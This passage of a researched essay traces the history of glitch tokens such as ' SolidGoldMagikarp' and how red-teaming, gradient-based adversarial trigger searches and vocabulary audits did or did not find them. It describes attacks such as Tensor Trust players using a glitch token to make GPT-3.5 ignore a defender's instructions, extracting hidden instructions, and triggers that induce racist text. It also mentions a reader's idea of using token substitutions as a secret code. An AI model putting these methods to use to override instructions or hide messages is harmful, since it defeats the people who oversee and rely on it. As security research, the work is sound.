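Scherlis's aims also led him away from the test. He used GPT-2 and GPT-3 to look up what the strings meant, and he hoped that researchers would one day be able to get such answers from the weights without running the model. In early 2023, he wrote in *Adam Scherlis's Shortform*, a page of brief notes on LessWrong, that he hadn't checked the model's behaviour on his rare tokens and that it was probably worth doing. He had the strings and a plausible cause, and had in fact prompted models with a few of the strings. But he had never tested whether a model could handle them correctly, which would have taken only a request to repeat one.

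### The week before publication

Scherlis learned of the failure from a tweet by janus, a pseudonymous researcher who studies how language models behave. The timestamp encoded in the tweet's address shows that janus posted it on 29 January 2023, a week before the official date of Rumbelow and Watkins's post.

Scherlis then described how ChatGPT treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" without indicating any difference. His favourite demonstration was to ask whether G. K. Chesterton had wanted to SolidGoldMagikarp the wealth of industrial civilisation. (Chesterton supported distributism, the view that property should be widely shared.) As a more rigorous test, he suggested asking ChatGPT to repeat a few random words, with the token included among them. He attributed the behaviour to the same kind of mismatch he had suggested in 2021.

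The note has all three parts of a full discovery, and it probably appeared before Rumbelow and Watkins's post. A reader added a link to their post under the note late on 4 February, a few hours before the post's official date.

The note is hard to count as a second discovery, though, because the news had probably come from Rumbelow and Watkins. They had been working on the tokens in January, and their post quotes a remark by janus about how the instruction-trained models behave. A few days later, janus credited them with the discovery in an article for EleutherAI. The note does show how little was missing from the 2021 study, since Scherlis published an explanation at most six days after seeing one failure.

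A reader immediately objected that they could see why a model might be confused by a rare token, but not why it would consistently mistake the token for one particular word. Scherlis replied that the embedding space has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens, so some embeddings must overlap. Training pushes common tokens apart but does little to separate rare ones. He guessed that the closest vector to " SolidGoldMagikarp" was the one for "distribute", and that the "distribute" vector was either longer or surrounded by a region that the model had learned to treat as "distribute". He had seen the first effect in GPT-2 without its layers. Outsiders couldn't check either possibility because OpenAI had not released the embeddings.

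In another reply, a reader prompted by a single example of the failure proposed asking the model to define every token in the vocabulary, starting from the end, where the rarest tokens should be. To avoid reading 50,000 answers, the reader would sort them by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the token into the word the model substituted for it. It takes two changes to turn "bsite" into "website", but at least fourteen to turn "SolidGoldMagikarp" into "distribute", so the strangest substitutions would come first. The reader also pointed out that people could use such substitutions as a secret code.

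### Leo Gao's favourite token

A Twitter thread may contain an independent sighting. When someone asked for people's favourite language model tokens, one person answered " SolidGoldMagikarp", which had remained a single token since GPT-2, and credited @nabla_theta, the account of AI researcher Leo Gao. Someone in the thread also challenged readers to get GPT-3 to repeat the token.

A later post in the thread described using the failure to tell OpenAI models apart, since different models gave different wrong answers when asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp".

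| Model | Answer |
|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 (a base model) | often "distribute" or "disperse" |
| text-davinci-002 | reliably "disperse" |
| text-davinci-003 | very reliably "distribute" |
| ChatGPT | very reliably "distribute" |

OpenAI called this family GPT-3.5. Instruction-trained models outside it behaved quite differently, so a wrong answer could serve as a fingerprint linking an instruction-trained model to its base model. The article for EleutherAI developed this method and used it to identify the base models of several OpenAI models. It grew out of a colleague's suggestion that models could be told apart by how they respond to inputs unlike anything in their training data.

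The fingerprinting post went up just before 01:00 UTC on 2 February 2023. The posts above it are older, but it isn't clear by how much. If the challenge to repeat the token came before janus's tweet, somebody had probably noticed the failure independently, perhaps by reading through the vocabulary for fun. Otherwise, the idea could easily have come from the tweet.

The credit to Gao suggests that he had known the string for some time, since by February janus or Rumbelow and Watkins would have been the obvious people to credit. He probably came across it independently. The evidence for an independent sighting of the failure is weak, because the credit is only for the string and nobody in the exchange offered a cause.

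### Users who noticed something odd

By January 2023, some of ChatGPT's many users may have triggered the fault by accident. A reader of Rumbelow and Watkins's post linked to a thread on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT from about two weeks earlier, whose title described a "truly bizarre" mistake that ChatGPT kept making. The reader thought the users had stumbled on something like the glitch tokens, but wasn't sure whether it was the full effect or a milder one.

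The glitch token TPPStreamerBot is the name of a bot that reposted messages from the streamer behind Twitch Plays Pokémon, an online event in which thousands of viewers controlled one game together. Some time before 2023, the bot's creator typed one of their other usernames into Talk to Transformer, a public website that used GPT-2 to continue any text a visitor entered. The continuation contained the bot's name and text in the format of its posts, although the creator had never used that username in connection with the bot.

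This is nearly the opposite of the failure Rumbelow and Watkins described. GPT-2 produced the name without anyone asking for it, so its training data must have included at least some of the bot's posts. The link to the creator's other username was probably a coincidence, since an unusual username naturally cues text full of usernames. The creator took the output as a curiosity about the username and had no reason to investigate the token.

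Another reader had noticed the cause of the failure. This reader had found that certain accented characters in GPT-2 had very small, random-looking embeddings, so similar to one another that they seemed to have had no training at all. The reader gave no date and didn't mention trying the characters in a prompt.

Another commenter may have narrowly missed the tokens. The commenter had run experiments similar to the prompt-generation work about two months earlier, but did not mention seeing the odd tokens in them. With Rumbelow and Watkins's set-up, the tokens turned up on the commenter's first attempt. If they didn't appear in the earlier experiments, the discovery depended on details such as the starting point of the search, and another team building the same sort of tool might have missed them.

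The Bitcoin developer whose username is the token " gmaxwell" also commented under the post. He was surprised to be on the list and could not remember ever complaining about a GPT model's output concerning him, though one might expect people to find these tokens by asking a chatbot about themselves.

### The same geometry in academic work

Researchers had worked out much of the mathematics before anyone identified " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a glitch token. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović's *Hubs in Space* (2010) studied hubness, the effect that kept putting a few glitch tokens next to Rumbelow and Watkins's cluster centres. It showed that points close to the average of the data are especially likely to become these common neighbours, or hubs. Hubness had earlier puzzled researchers who built software to find similar-sounding music, because the software so often suggested Joni Mitchell's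 "Don Juan's Reckless Daughter".

The reader who raised hubness under the 2023 posts thought it made the whole phenomenon uninteresting. Hubness does explain why the strings kept appearing. But many hubs are ordinary data points, as the song was, so hubness doesn't explain why ChatGPT turned one of the strings into "distribute".

Jun Gao and colleagues (2019) came closer to the cause in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*. (Jun Gao and Leo Gao are different people.) They studied words that never occur in the training text. If some direction has a negative dot product with every final vector the model produces, training can push the output vectors of these words in that direction without limit, and they all drift that way together.

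Suppose a model produces only the vectors (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, −1). The direction (−1, −1) gives them scores of −3, −3 and −2, so an absent word can keep moving that way and its scores will keep falling. If the model also produces (−2, −2), the same direction gives that vector a score of +4. No direction gives all four vectors a negative score, because (1, 2) and (2, 1) add up to (3, 3), which points opposite to (−2, −2).

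Gao and colleagues argued that rare words behave in much the same way, and that this crowds embeddings into a narrow cone. Demeter and colleagues then proved that a model may never be able to give some words its top score. In *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2022), Sangwon Yu and colleagues traced the crowding to one part of the training signal for rare tokens, which also distorts the embeddings of common ones.

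These papers treated rare words as a source of slightly worse text and proposed ways to improve it. Gao and colleagues, for instance, added a penalty for embeddings that point in similar directions, and measured the effect on language modelling and translation. Researchers with that goal look at averages over a test set, and a token that never occurs in the test set doesn't affect them, however badly the model handles it.

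### Which sightings were on record

The table lists the sightings roughly by date, with undated recollections at the end.

| Sighting | Date | Strings | Failure | Cause | Account written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radovanović and colleagues | 2010 | no | no | why a few points are near so many others | at the time |
| Jun Gao and colleagues | 2019 | no | no | why absent words crowd together | at the time |
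| Demeter and colleagues | 2020 | no | some words can never score highest | partly | at the time |
| Scherlis's study of GPT2-small | December 2021 | yes | only without the model's layers | yes | at the time |
| r/ChatGPT thread | January 2023 | unclear | possibly | no | at the time, but linked to the tokens later |
| janus's tweet | 29 January 2023 | yes | yes | unclear | at the time, probably not independent |
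| Twitter thread crediting Leo Gao | by 2 February 2023 | yes | yes | no | at the time, perhaps not independent |
| Scherlis's note on ChatGPT | by 4 February 2023 | yes | yes | yes | at the time, not independent |
| Creator of TPPStreamerBot | before 2023 | one | a strange continuation | no | from memory |
| Reader who saw accented characters | unknown | different ones | no | yes | from memory |

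No independent account from before January 2023 has all three parts. Scherlis's study comes closest, and it is also the best evidence, because he wrote it before anyone knew how the strings would affect ChatGPT.

The recollections deserve less weight. One reader noted that Rumbelow and Watkins's post was the tenth-highest-rated in LessWrong's history. A post that popular will prompt some readers to search their memories for anything similar, and an odd completion from years earlier is easier to attribute to a glitch token once people are discussing them. Without the post, the bot's creator would probably never have mentioned the one they remembered.

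Other people may have seen these tokens misbehave without recording it. Someone who saw ChatGPT turn a username into a number in December 2022 had little reason to write it down. Any reports from that time are also harder to find today, because the term "glitch token" came into use only after the post. The list is therefore probably incomplete as well as influenced by hindsight, so it is hard to estimate a rate of discovery from it.

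## What red-teamers and automated attack searches found

Scherlis had the strings but never asked a model to repeat one. Red-teamers, by contrast, routinely prompted models and recorded what went wrong, but they had no reason to read through a vocabulary. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces red-teaming to American military simulations of the 1960s, which were meant to anticipate Soviet threats. Red-teamers still start by considering what an adversary would want, which would rarely include making a chatbot get a username wrong.

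### Testing by crowdworkers, by a chatbot and by experts

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models by 324 crowdworkers. The workers held open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and tried to get it to say offensive or harmful things. They kept to one topic per attack and described their plan before they began. After each message they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end they rated their success from 0 to 4.

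Reviewers later labelled 1,000 of the conversations by topic. The most common labels were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and unethical behaviour such as lying. Ganguli and colleagues don't mention anomalous tokens in their account of these results. The reviewers labelled many conversations "Other", so a few of those could have involved such tokens.

The crowdworkers also missed attacks that were much easier to think of. The models had trained partly on Python code, but Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that involved writing code. In their own informal tests, they got harmful replies by asking the assistant to play a malevolent character, which they had not seen in the workers' data either. Pay may have been part of the reason. Most workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, and some saved time by reusing a template, such as asking for insults that start with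 a given letter. Someone working at that rate has little reason to investigate a strange reply.

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used a language model in place of human testers. DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher wrote half a million questions, a chatbot based on Gopher answered them, and a smaller model flagged 18,444 of the answers, or 3.7 per cent, as offensive. When Perez and colleagues trained the question-writer to provoke offensive answers, one version succeeded more than 40 per cent of the time, but it mostly repeated one successful approach, with 78 per cent of its questions containing the word "invisible".

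Perez and colleagues excluded nonsense deliberately, because they wanted failures that ordinary users might run into. Their method would probably have kept glitch tokens out anyway. The question-writer and the chatbot were both versions of Gopher, so they presumably shared a vocabulary and its under-trained tokens, which a model almost never writes. Suppose Gopher gave one of them a one-in-a-billion chance at each position. Half a million questions of 15 tokens each have 7.5 million positions, so the token would appear 0.0075 times on average. In practice it would not appear at all, because at each step the program sampled only from the most likely tokens, those that together made up 95 per cent of the probability. A language model is therefore a poor tool for finding its own glitch tokens by this route. (It could still spell out such a string in smaller pieces, which the chatbot's tokenizer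 might then join, but only if it had learned the string somewhere.)

OpenAI's testing of GPT-4 overlapped with the January 2023 discovery. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 to probe early versions of the model. The report defines red-teaming as a structured search for flaws in a plan, an organisation or a technical system, and a glitch token would count as such a flaw. The released model still garbled " davidjl" in the answers that Willison collected. This is only weak evidence that the experts missed the fault. They may have reported it privately, and a developer can't easily change a vocabulary after training a model on it. Ganguli and colleagues note that most organisations have strong incentives not to share what their red teams find.

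### Why an odd answer didn't count

To find a glitch token, a tester first had to type one. People rarely type "EngineDebug" or "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", and they have even less reason to when trying to provoke an insult. Testers were more likely to type usernames. Ganguli and colleagues found a cluster of 916 attacks that tried to extract personal information, and one of those workers could conceivably have asked about a Reddit user. But the name would have caused a glitch only if it was an under-trained token in Anthropic's vocabulary. The researchers also knew that the assistant made up addresses, so an answer about the wrong person would have looked like another fabrication.

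The tester also had to treat the answer as a failure. ChatGPT's answer "distribute" was harmless, so a crowdworker would have rated that conversation 0, and Perez and colleagues' classifier would not have flagged it. Some glitch tokens produced insults, such as "You're a jerk", which the classifier would probably have flagged. But the insult would have been one of more than 18,000 offensive answers. Perez and colleagues looked for patterns by sorting the questions behind those answers into 100 clusters, and they could easily have overlooked a single question containing a strange string.

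The red-teamers in these studies probably never saw a glitch token, so the studies are poor tests of whether they could recognise one. Automated search is a better test because it can put any token in the vocabulary into a prompt, including those nobody would type.

### How a search ranks tokens

Testing all 50,257 tokens at every position of a prompt would take too long, so the searches of 2019 and 2020 used a shortcut. The program first calculates a gradient, g, which is the direction in which moving a token's embedding would most increase the probability of the desired output. If a token with embedding e is replaced by one with embedding e′, the log of that probability should change by about

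(e′ − e)·g.

The current embedding e is the same for every candidate, so the ranking depends only on e′·g. The program then runs the model on the highest-scoring tokens.

This score is a dot product, like a model's output scores, so a token inside the convex hull of the others can never come first. It could still make the shortlist, but that is unlikely if it lies near the centroid, because a token exactly at the centroid always gets the average score, whatever g is.

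If the gradient g points in a direction unrelated to the embeddings, each token's score varies around the mean by an amount proportional to the token's distance from the centroid. A token at the average distance, 3.39, has to score about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean to reach the top 100 of GPT2-small's 50,257 tokens. " externalToEVA" is only 1.53 from the centroid, so it would have to score 2.9 × 3.39 / 1.53 = 6.4 of its own standard deviations above the mean, which would happen about once in ten billion tries if the scores follow a bell curve. Real gradients are not random, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that this kind of search would seldom try the most central glitch tokens.

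So the property that made Rumbelow and Watkins repeatedly come across " SolidGoldMagikarp" would have hidden it from an attacker using the same model.

It wouldn't have hidden the few glitch tokens, such as "soDeliveryDate", that lie far from GPT2-small's centroid. By the same calculation, a token at a distance of 5 would be about thirteen times as likely to make the shortlist as one at the average distance. In GPT2-xl, where the glitch tokens are mostly far from the centroid, an attacker would have been much more likely to find them.

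### The 2019 triggers

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) used this kind of search to find short sequences of tokens that push a model towards a chosen output, whatever other text comes with them. The targets were text classifiers, question-answering systems and the smallest GPT-2 model. For GPT-2, the search looked for a sequence that would make the model write racist text, and it could use any token in the vocabulary.

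The automated search by Wallace and colleagues returned a sequence of six tokens. Of 100 texts that GPT-2 wrote after this sequence, 63 were explicitly racist. For a larger GPT-2, the count was 58 out of 100. None of the six tokens is on the list of 141 glitch tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins published. Wallace and colleagues also do not describe a token that a model cannot repeat.

Wallace and colleagues may have come very close, though. Their search needs a starting sequence, and they normally repeated a common word or letter. In an appendix, they mention that they also tried repeating the token closest to the mean of all the embeddings, with similar results. The same measurement led Rumbelow and Watkins to the glitch tokens more than three years later. The appendix doesn't name the token or the model. If the model was the smallest GPT-2, the token was " externalToEVA", and their starting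 sequence consisted entirely of copies of a glitch token. They were studying what the search produced, so they had no reason to say more about its starting point.

Wallace and colleagues also investigated why their triggers worked. They found that one classifier, which is trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another, relied on quirks of its training data. Adding the word "nobody" made it label more than 99 per cent of true inferences as contradictions, because "nobody" was strongly associated with contradictions in that data. They did a similar analysis for question answering but not for GPT-2. They called the GPT-2 triggers "nonsensical" and suggested looking for grammatical ones.

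After the 2023 post appeared, a commenter named Eric Wallace, which is also the name of the 2019 paper's first author, wrote that the paper did the same thing. The paper had indeed already shown how to search for a prompt that produces a chosen output, which was the purpose of Rumbelow and Watkins's tool. Another reader, who had skimmed the paper, replied that it didn't seem to find tokens like " SolidGoldMagikarp", and the paper neither lists nor describes any.

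### The same search, used to test knowledge

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) adapted the search to a harmless purpose, testing which facts a model had learned by looking for the prompts that best brought them out. To test whether a model knows which instrument a musician plays, for instance, the program puts several tokens after the musician's name and keeps changing them to make the model name the right instrument as often as possible.

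Shin and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa, two models that fill in missing words. RoBERTa matters here because it uses GPT-2's vocabulary almost unchanged. For the fact-finding prompts, they barred proper nouns so that the program couldn't simply put common answers in the prompt. The rule might also have excluded usernames, but it didn't catch every proper noun, since "Trump", "Keefe" and "Liverpool" all appear in the published RoBERTa prompts.

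Those prompts contain none of the 141 listed glitch tokens, but they do contain fragments such as "raditional", "manoeuv" and "scaven", which look like leftovers from "traditional", "manoeuvre" and "scavenger". These fragments resemble the tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins later called "merely confused". So an automated search had probably picked out some rarely used tokens by 2020, though of this milder kind.

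Shin and colleagues noticed that the prompts for RoBERTa tended to contain more irrelevant words than those for BERT. They were also surprised that RoBERTa recalled facts no better than BERT, and thought this worth investigating. Someone investigating it might have found under-trained tokens, but there is no particular reason to think that these tokens caused the difference.

The absence of listed glitch tokens from the two papers is weak evidence, because together they print only about 100 tokens that a search chose from GPT-2's vocabulary or RoBERTa's version of it. If the searches had picked tokens at random, the expected number of glitch tokens would be 100 × 141 / 50,257, or about 0.28, and there would be roughly a 75 per cent chance of seeing none. The searches considered many more tokens, but the papers print only those the searches selected.

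### Making the nonsense readable

Researchers who followed up the 2019 work mostly treated strange triggers as a weakness of the attack, because a person or a simple filter could spot them. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes how to produce triggers that look natural to people. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), which has nearly the same title as the original paper, calls ungrammatical triggers a shortcoming and also tries to replace them with sensible text.

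Rewarding natural-looking text makes sense for an attacker, who wants the trigger to go unnoticed, and for a defender who wants to prepare for the hardest attacks. But it also steers the search away from strings like "EStreamFrame". As these search methods got better at producing readable triggers, they probably became less likely to find glitch tokens.

The target also affects which tokens a search picks. After reading the 2023 post, one person ran a related search on GPT-2 with " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the desired output. The search could raise the token's probability above 99 per cent by changing a tenth of the prompt, but it did so by inserting " SolidGoldMagikarp" wherever it could. With a penalty for repeating the target, it did not succeed in about an hour. The first search used the glitch token heavily only because someone who already knew about the token had made it the target.

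### Players who used a glitch token

The online game Tensor Trust shows what happened once attackers could read about glitch tokens. Toyer and colleagues (2023) describe the game in *Tensor Trust*. Each player writes instructions telling OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to grant access only to someone who enters a secret code. Other players, who can't see the instructions or the code, try to trick the model into letting them in. Successful attackers take some of the defender's in-game money.

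The players submitted 126,808 attacks. Toyer and colleagues sorted 3,912 successful ones by strategy and found that 83 of them, about 2 per cent, used the same rare token, though they warn that the sorting was rough. Adding the token often made the model ignore the defender's instructions. The trick spread widely a few weeks after the game began, partly because players could study attacks on their own accounts and copy what worked.

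The players discovered that the token helped them win, but they probably hadn't found the token themselves. Toyer and colleagues trace it to a list of glitch tokens for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that Martin Fell published on LessWrong in 2023, after the original discovery.

The players also exploited an error in OpenAI's service that could occur when they asked the model to write the special marker that ends a chat message. Toyer and colleagues credit the players with discovering this and cite no earlier source, so the players may have found it independently. The error seems to come from how the service processes reserved markers, not from a lack of training, so the marker isn't a glitch token. But the exploit suggests that people trying to beat a model will experiment with odd strings and keep the ones that work.

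A player who had discovered a glitch token independently would have had good reason to use it but little reason to explain it. The failure might still have become public, because Toyer and colleagues analysed the attacks and would have noticed a popular string that didn't look like an instruction. As it happened, glitch tokens had already been documented, so the researchers could look the string up.

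*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), which reports on a worldwide prompt-hacking competition, lists "anomalous token attacks" in its catalogue of techniques. It cites Rumbelow and Watkins and calls such attacks theoretical, which suggests that the organisers had no clear example from the contestants. The competition is therefore not evidence of an independent discovery either.

### Glitch tokens in optimised attacks

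The best evidence that automated attacks can lead to glitch tokens comes from *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, by Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024). They attacked several chat models, mostly a small version of Meta's LLaMA-2, trying, for example, to make them reveal their hidden instructions or produce endless text. Their search method builds on the 2019 and 2020 methods.

Geiping and colleagues then counted how often each token occurred across all their attacks. Many of the common tokens had an obvious use: brackets and punctuation helped make a prompt look like code, and a piece of LLaMA-2's turn marker helped confuse the model about who was speaking. But the most frequent tokens also included several long strings from repetitive web pages, which the researchers identified as glitch tokens. They stressed that they had found these as a by-product of the attacks, not by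 analysing the tokenizer. As far as they knew, nobody had reported such tokens in LLaMA's vocabulary before.

Geiping and colleagues blamed glitch tokens on poor oversight of how developers build tokenizers. They recommended auditing vocabularies for these tokens or building the vocabularies from better text. The abstract of their paper, *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, argues that glitch tokens should be removed for security reasons.

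This is good evidence that a search can select such tokens, and a reason not to rely too heavily on the calculation for GPT2-small, which is a different model with a different vocabulary. It is weaker evidence that the tokens worked because they were under-trained. One of the five that Geiping and colleagues list is the name of a popular Java framework, which must be common in code. Many of their attacks worked by making the model treat the prompt as code, so the search may have chosen some of these tokens for their association with programming. A frequency count can't distinguish the two explanations. It would help to test whether successful attacks still work without the tokens, and whether the model can repeat each token.

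Geiping and colleagues' attacks led them to the strings, but they also knew about the earlier discovery. They cite Rumbelow and Watkins, use the term "glitch tokens" and give the explanation that was standard by then.

Without the 2023 posts, the researchers would have had a table of frequent tokens with a few unexplained entries. They would probably have noticed these entries, since they had made the table to see which tokens the attacks relied on. They could also have examined the embeddings, because LLaMA-2's weights were public. It is less certain that they would have asked the model to repeat the strings, since they already had what they wanted from the attacks and might have classed the strings as "code", along with the brackets. Wallace and colleagues had GPT-2's weights in 2019 and had apparently looked up a token at the centre of some model's embeddings, but they did not pursue it.

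Researchers can also use gradient search to look for glitch tokens directly. *GlitchMiner* (2024) describes one such method, and it too traces interest in these tokens to Rumbelow and Watkins. Gradient-guided searches over a vocabulary had existed since at least 2019, so someone could have tried this years earlier if they had known to look for such a fault.

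## What vocabulary sweeps and tokenizer audits found

Attack searches find a glitch token only if it happens to help the attack. An audit can check every token, because the vocabulary is a finite list. The simplest kind is a vocabulary sweep like the one Rumbelow and Watkins ran on GPT-3. A weight-based check ranks tokens by how untrained their embeddings look, then prompts the model with only the most suspicious ones. This takes far fewer prompts than a sweep but requires access to the model's weights.

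### A weight-based check, step by step

Land and Bartolo ran a weight-based check on 24 open models. Their program first uses only the tokenizer, converting each token to its string and the string back to tokens. If the result differs from the original token, no typed text can produce that token, and they call it unreachable. They set aside unreachable tokens and tokens that hold only some of the bytes of a character, because neither kind suits an automatic prompt.

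This step finds mistakes without needing a language model. Land and Bartolo, who worked at Cohere, found more than 1,400 unreachable, manually added emoji tokens in the company's own Command R models. The tokenizer for Google's Gemma was splitting HTML tags that were supposed to be single tokens, and Google released a fix after hearing about it.

The second step ranks the remaining tokens. With separate input and output tables, the shortest input rows come first. With a shared table, Land and Bartolo first pick some tokens that the model has almost certainly never seen, such as reserved placeholders or the bytes F5 to FF, which never occur in standard UTF-8 text. They average the vectors of these tokens to get a reference vector u, and calculate for each token i

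1 − (w_i·u) / (|w_i||u|).

This is the cosine distance. It is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. Suppose two unused tokens have the vectors (−3, −1) and (−1, −3), so that u is (−2, −2). A token at (−4, −3) is at a cosine distance of 0.01, which makes it a strong suspect. A token at (3, −4) has the same length, but its cosine distance is 0.86, so it ranks much lower.

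In the third step, the program prompts the model with the top 2 per cent of tokens. The prompts are so repetitive that the model would give any ordinary token a high probability. The program confirms a token only if its probability stays below 1 per cent in every version of the prompt.

They could check the ranking on OLMo v1.7 because its developers supplied counts of how often each token occurred in training. The ranking followed the counts closely, even among common tokens. They also ran the third step on all 49,575 eligible tokens, which confirmed 191, including 175 in the top 2 per cent. Testing only the top 2 per cent therefore took a fiftieth of the prompts and missed about one in twelve of the confirmed tokens.

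| Model | Vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed | Confirmed share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba v0.1 | 65,536 | 1,280 | 6 | 0.01% |
| Command R+ | 255,029 | 5,012 | 75 | 0.03% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 | 0.06% |
| Command R | 255,029 | 5,012 | 306 | 0.12% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 0.31% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
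| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.62% |

Land and Bartolo put the usual share at 0.1 to 1 per cent of the vocabulary. The figures for Gemma 2B and Qwen1.5 are probably too low, because most of the tokens tested in those models failed and there must have been more below the cut-off. The vocabulary alone doesn't determine the number. Gemma 2B had about four times as many confirmed tokens as Gemma 7B, and Command R four times as many as the larger Command R+. (In Llama 2 the larger model had slightly more.)

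They also tested closed models, whose weights they couldn't read. Anthropic had published a tokenizer for Claude 2, so they searched it for long tokens contained in even longer ones, because the shorter tokens are likely to be left over from merges. Some of these, such as "CandidateFaciNum", caused problems in Claude 2.1, but none seemed to affect Claude 3. For OpenAI's models, they tested tokens they had flagged in open models that use the same vocabulary. Every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o failed on many of them.

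### Sweeping GPT-4 for $24.39

OpenAI gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a new vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, twice the size of GPT-2's, so the original list of glitch tokens no longer applied. Martin Fell searched the new vocabulary in 2023 and published a list of glitch tokens, which the Tensor Trust players used to find their token. His title, *A search for more ChatGPT / GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 "unspeakable" glitch tokens*, shows that he was following up the earlier discovery.

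Waligóra (2024), in *AnomaLLMy*, automated a sweep of GPT-4 using only OpenAI's paid interface. He told the model to repeat each message exactly and recorded the five most likely first tokens of the reply, with their probabilities. An ordinary token produces one very likely prediction, and on average the top prediction had a probability of 97.85 per cent.

He flagged a token if the model seemed unsure in any of three ways: the gap between its top two predictions was under 50 percentage points, more than 10 per cent of the probability fell outside the top five, or the entropy was above 1. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability. Using natural logarithms, it is 0 if the model is certain of one token and about 1.6 if five tokens are equally likely.

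Waligóra then asked GPT-4 ten times to repeat each flagged token, with random sampling on. This confirmed 478 tokens, just under half a per cent of the vocabulary, and cleared 1,143. For 413 of the confirmed tokens, most of the answers were wrong. The first scan took 18 hours, mostly because OpenAI limits how fast customers can send requests. It cost $19.00, and the second pass cost another $5.39.

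The count of 478 may well be too low, because a model that confidently replaces a token with one particular wrong word passes all three tests. OpenAI's earlier models did this when they turned " SolidGoldMagikarp" into "distribute".

Waligóra also tried a glitch token in a more realistic setting. He wrote a short C program with a function called "atrigesimal" and asked GPT-4 what it would print. GPT-4 correctly answered 42, but it called the function by five different wrong names in its response. Putting a space before the name splits it into three ordinary tokens, which removes the anomaly.

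### Tools that speed up the search

One sweep costs only a few dollars, but researchers who test many models want to send fewer prompts. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues first ran full sweeps on seven models, which used three vocabularies with a total of 182,517 tokens. They asked each model to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and classed a token as a glitch token if the model failed any of these tasks. They found 7,895 glitch tokens, or 4.3 per cent. For example, text-davinci-003 gave a sensible answer about the game studio Nitrome, but talked about curry when asked about "TheNitrome".

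Li and colleagues noticed that glitch tokens tend to cluster in embedding space, and built a detector, GlitchHunter, around this pattern. It links tokens into a graph based on their embeddings, divides the graph into dense groups, tests which groups look faulty, and repeats the process on those. GlitchHunter deliberately uses clustering to find glitch tokens, which Rumbelow and Watkins had found by accident with k-means. It needed 73 per cent fewer queries than an exhaustive search and found 63 per cent of the glitch tokens on average.

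In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) recorded how a model's middle layers respond to a small sample of labelled tokens and trained a simple classifier to separate the glitch tokens from the normal ones. Responses to the two kinds of token differed most in the layers near the output, which suggests that a small disturbance at the input grows as it passes through the model.

*GlitchMiner*, a 2024 preprint published at the AAAI conference in 2026, uses the gradient shortcut from the 2019 attack searches. Those searches used it to make a chosen output more likely, while GlitchMiner uses it to find tokens that raise the model's entropy. It considers only the 32 nearest neighbours of the current token, because the gradient's estimates become less accurate with distance. In the preprint's tests on ten models, the first 1,000 tokens it selected included 612 glitch tokens on average,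 and the next 1,000 added 368.

All three tools still prompt the model to repeat tokens, either to confirm suspected glitch tokens or to label examples. They make a search less work once someone has decided that failures to repeat a token are worth looking for.

### How common the fault is now

Counts of glitch tokens can differ enormously for almost the same model. Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 in Llama 2 7B. Zhang and colleagues asked the chat version of that model to repeat all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and it failed on 6,425, about a fifth.

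Judging by OLMo, the 2 per cent limit explains little of this gap. Most of it probably comes from different definitions of failure. Zhang and colleagues sent one request per token and required the exact token back, so a reply that dropped a leading space would have failed. Land and Bartolo varied their prompts to allow for such slips and counted only tokens that the model almost never produced. Waligóra's results support this explanation, since spaces and capital letters caused some of his false alarms.

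The newest figures come from *GlitchPatch*, for which Tang and colleagues swept ten open models in 2026. They used the same three tasks as Li and colleagues and accepted only exact answers.

| Model | Vocabulary | Fail to repeat | Fail any of the three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 6.8% | 11.9% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 7.9% | 13.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 262,144 | 8.3% | 13.8% |
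| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,256 | 9.1% | 17.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 32,000 | 9.6% | 19.5% |

The last column is hard to interpret because it includes tokens that fail only because the model miscounts their characters. Tang and colleagues argue that these failures mostly come from the token, since the models count correctly for at least 80 per cent of their vocabularies. But long strings are harder to count whether or not the model has seen them often. The repetition column is closer to what people usually mean by a glitch token, although it also includes trivial slips and incomplete characters.

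These numbers show that the fault persists in models released in 2026, but not that it has become more common since 2024, because the test is much stricter than Land and Bartolo's. Current open models seem to fail to repeat 7 to 10 per cent of their tokens exactly, with severe failures probably affecting around 1 per cent or less.

Some of the milder failures matter in practice. Tang and colleagues took 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models and put them into computer code, passages to copy and questions about named things. The models failed at least one of these tasks for 71 per cent of the tokens. One model identified "fort awesome" as a library of icons but described "fortawesome" as a game about building forts.

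The evidence is weaker for the strongest closed models. For GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, Tang and colleagues cite user reports instead of sweeps. The GPT-6 report describes an endless loop of repeated tokens, which can have causes other than glitch tokens.

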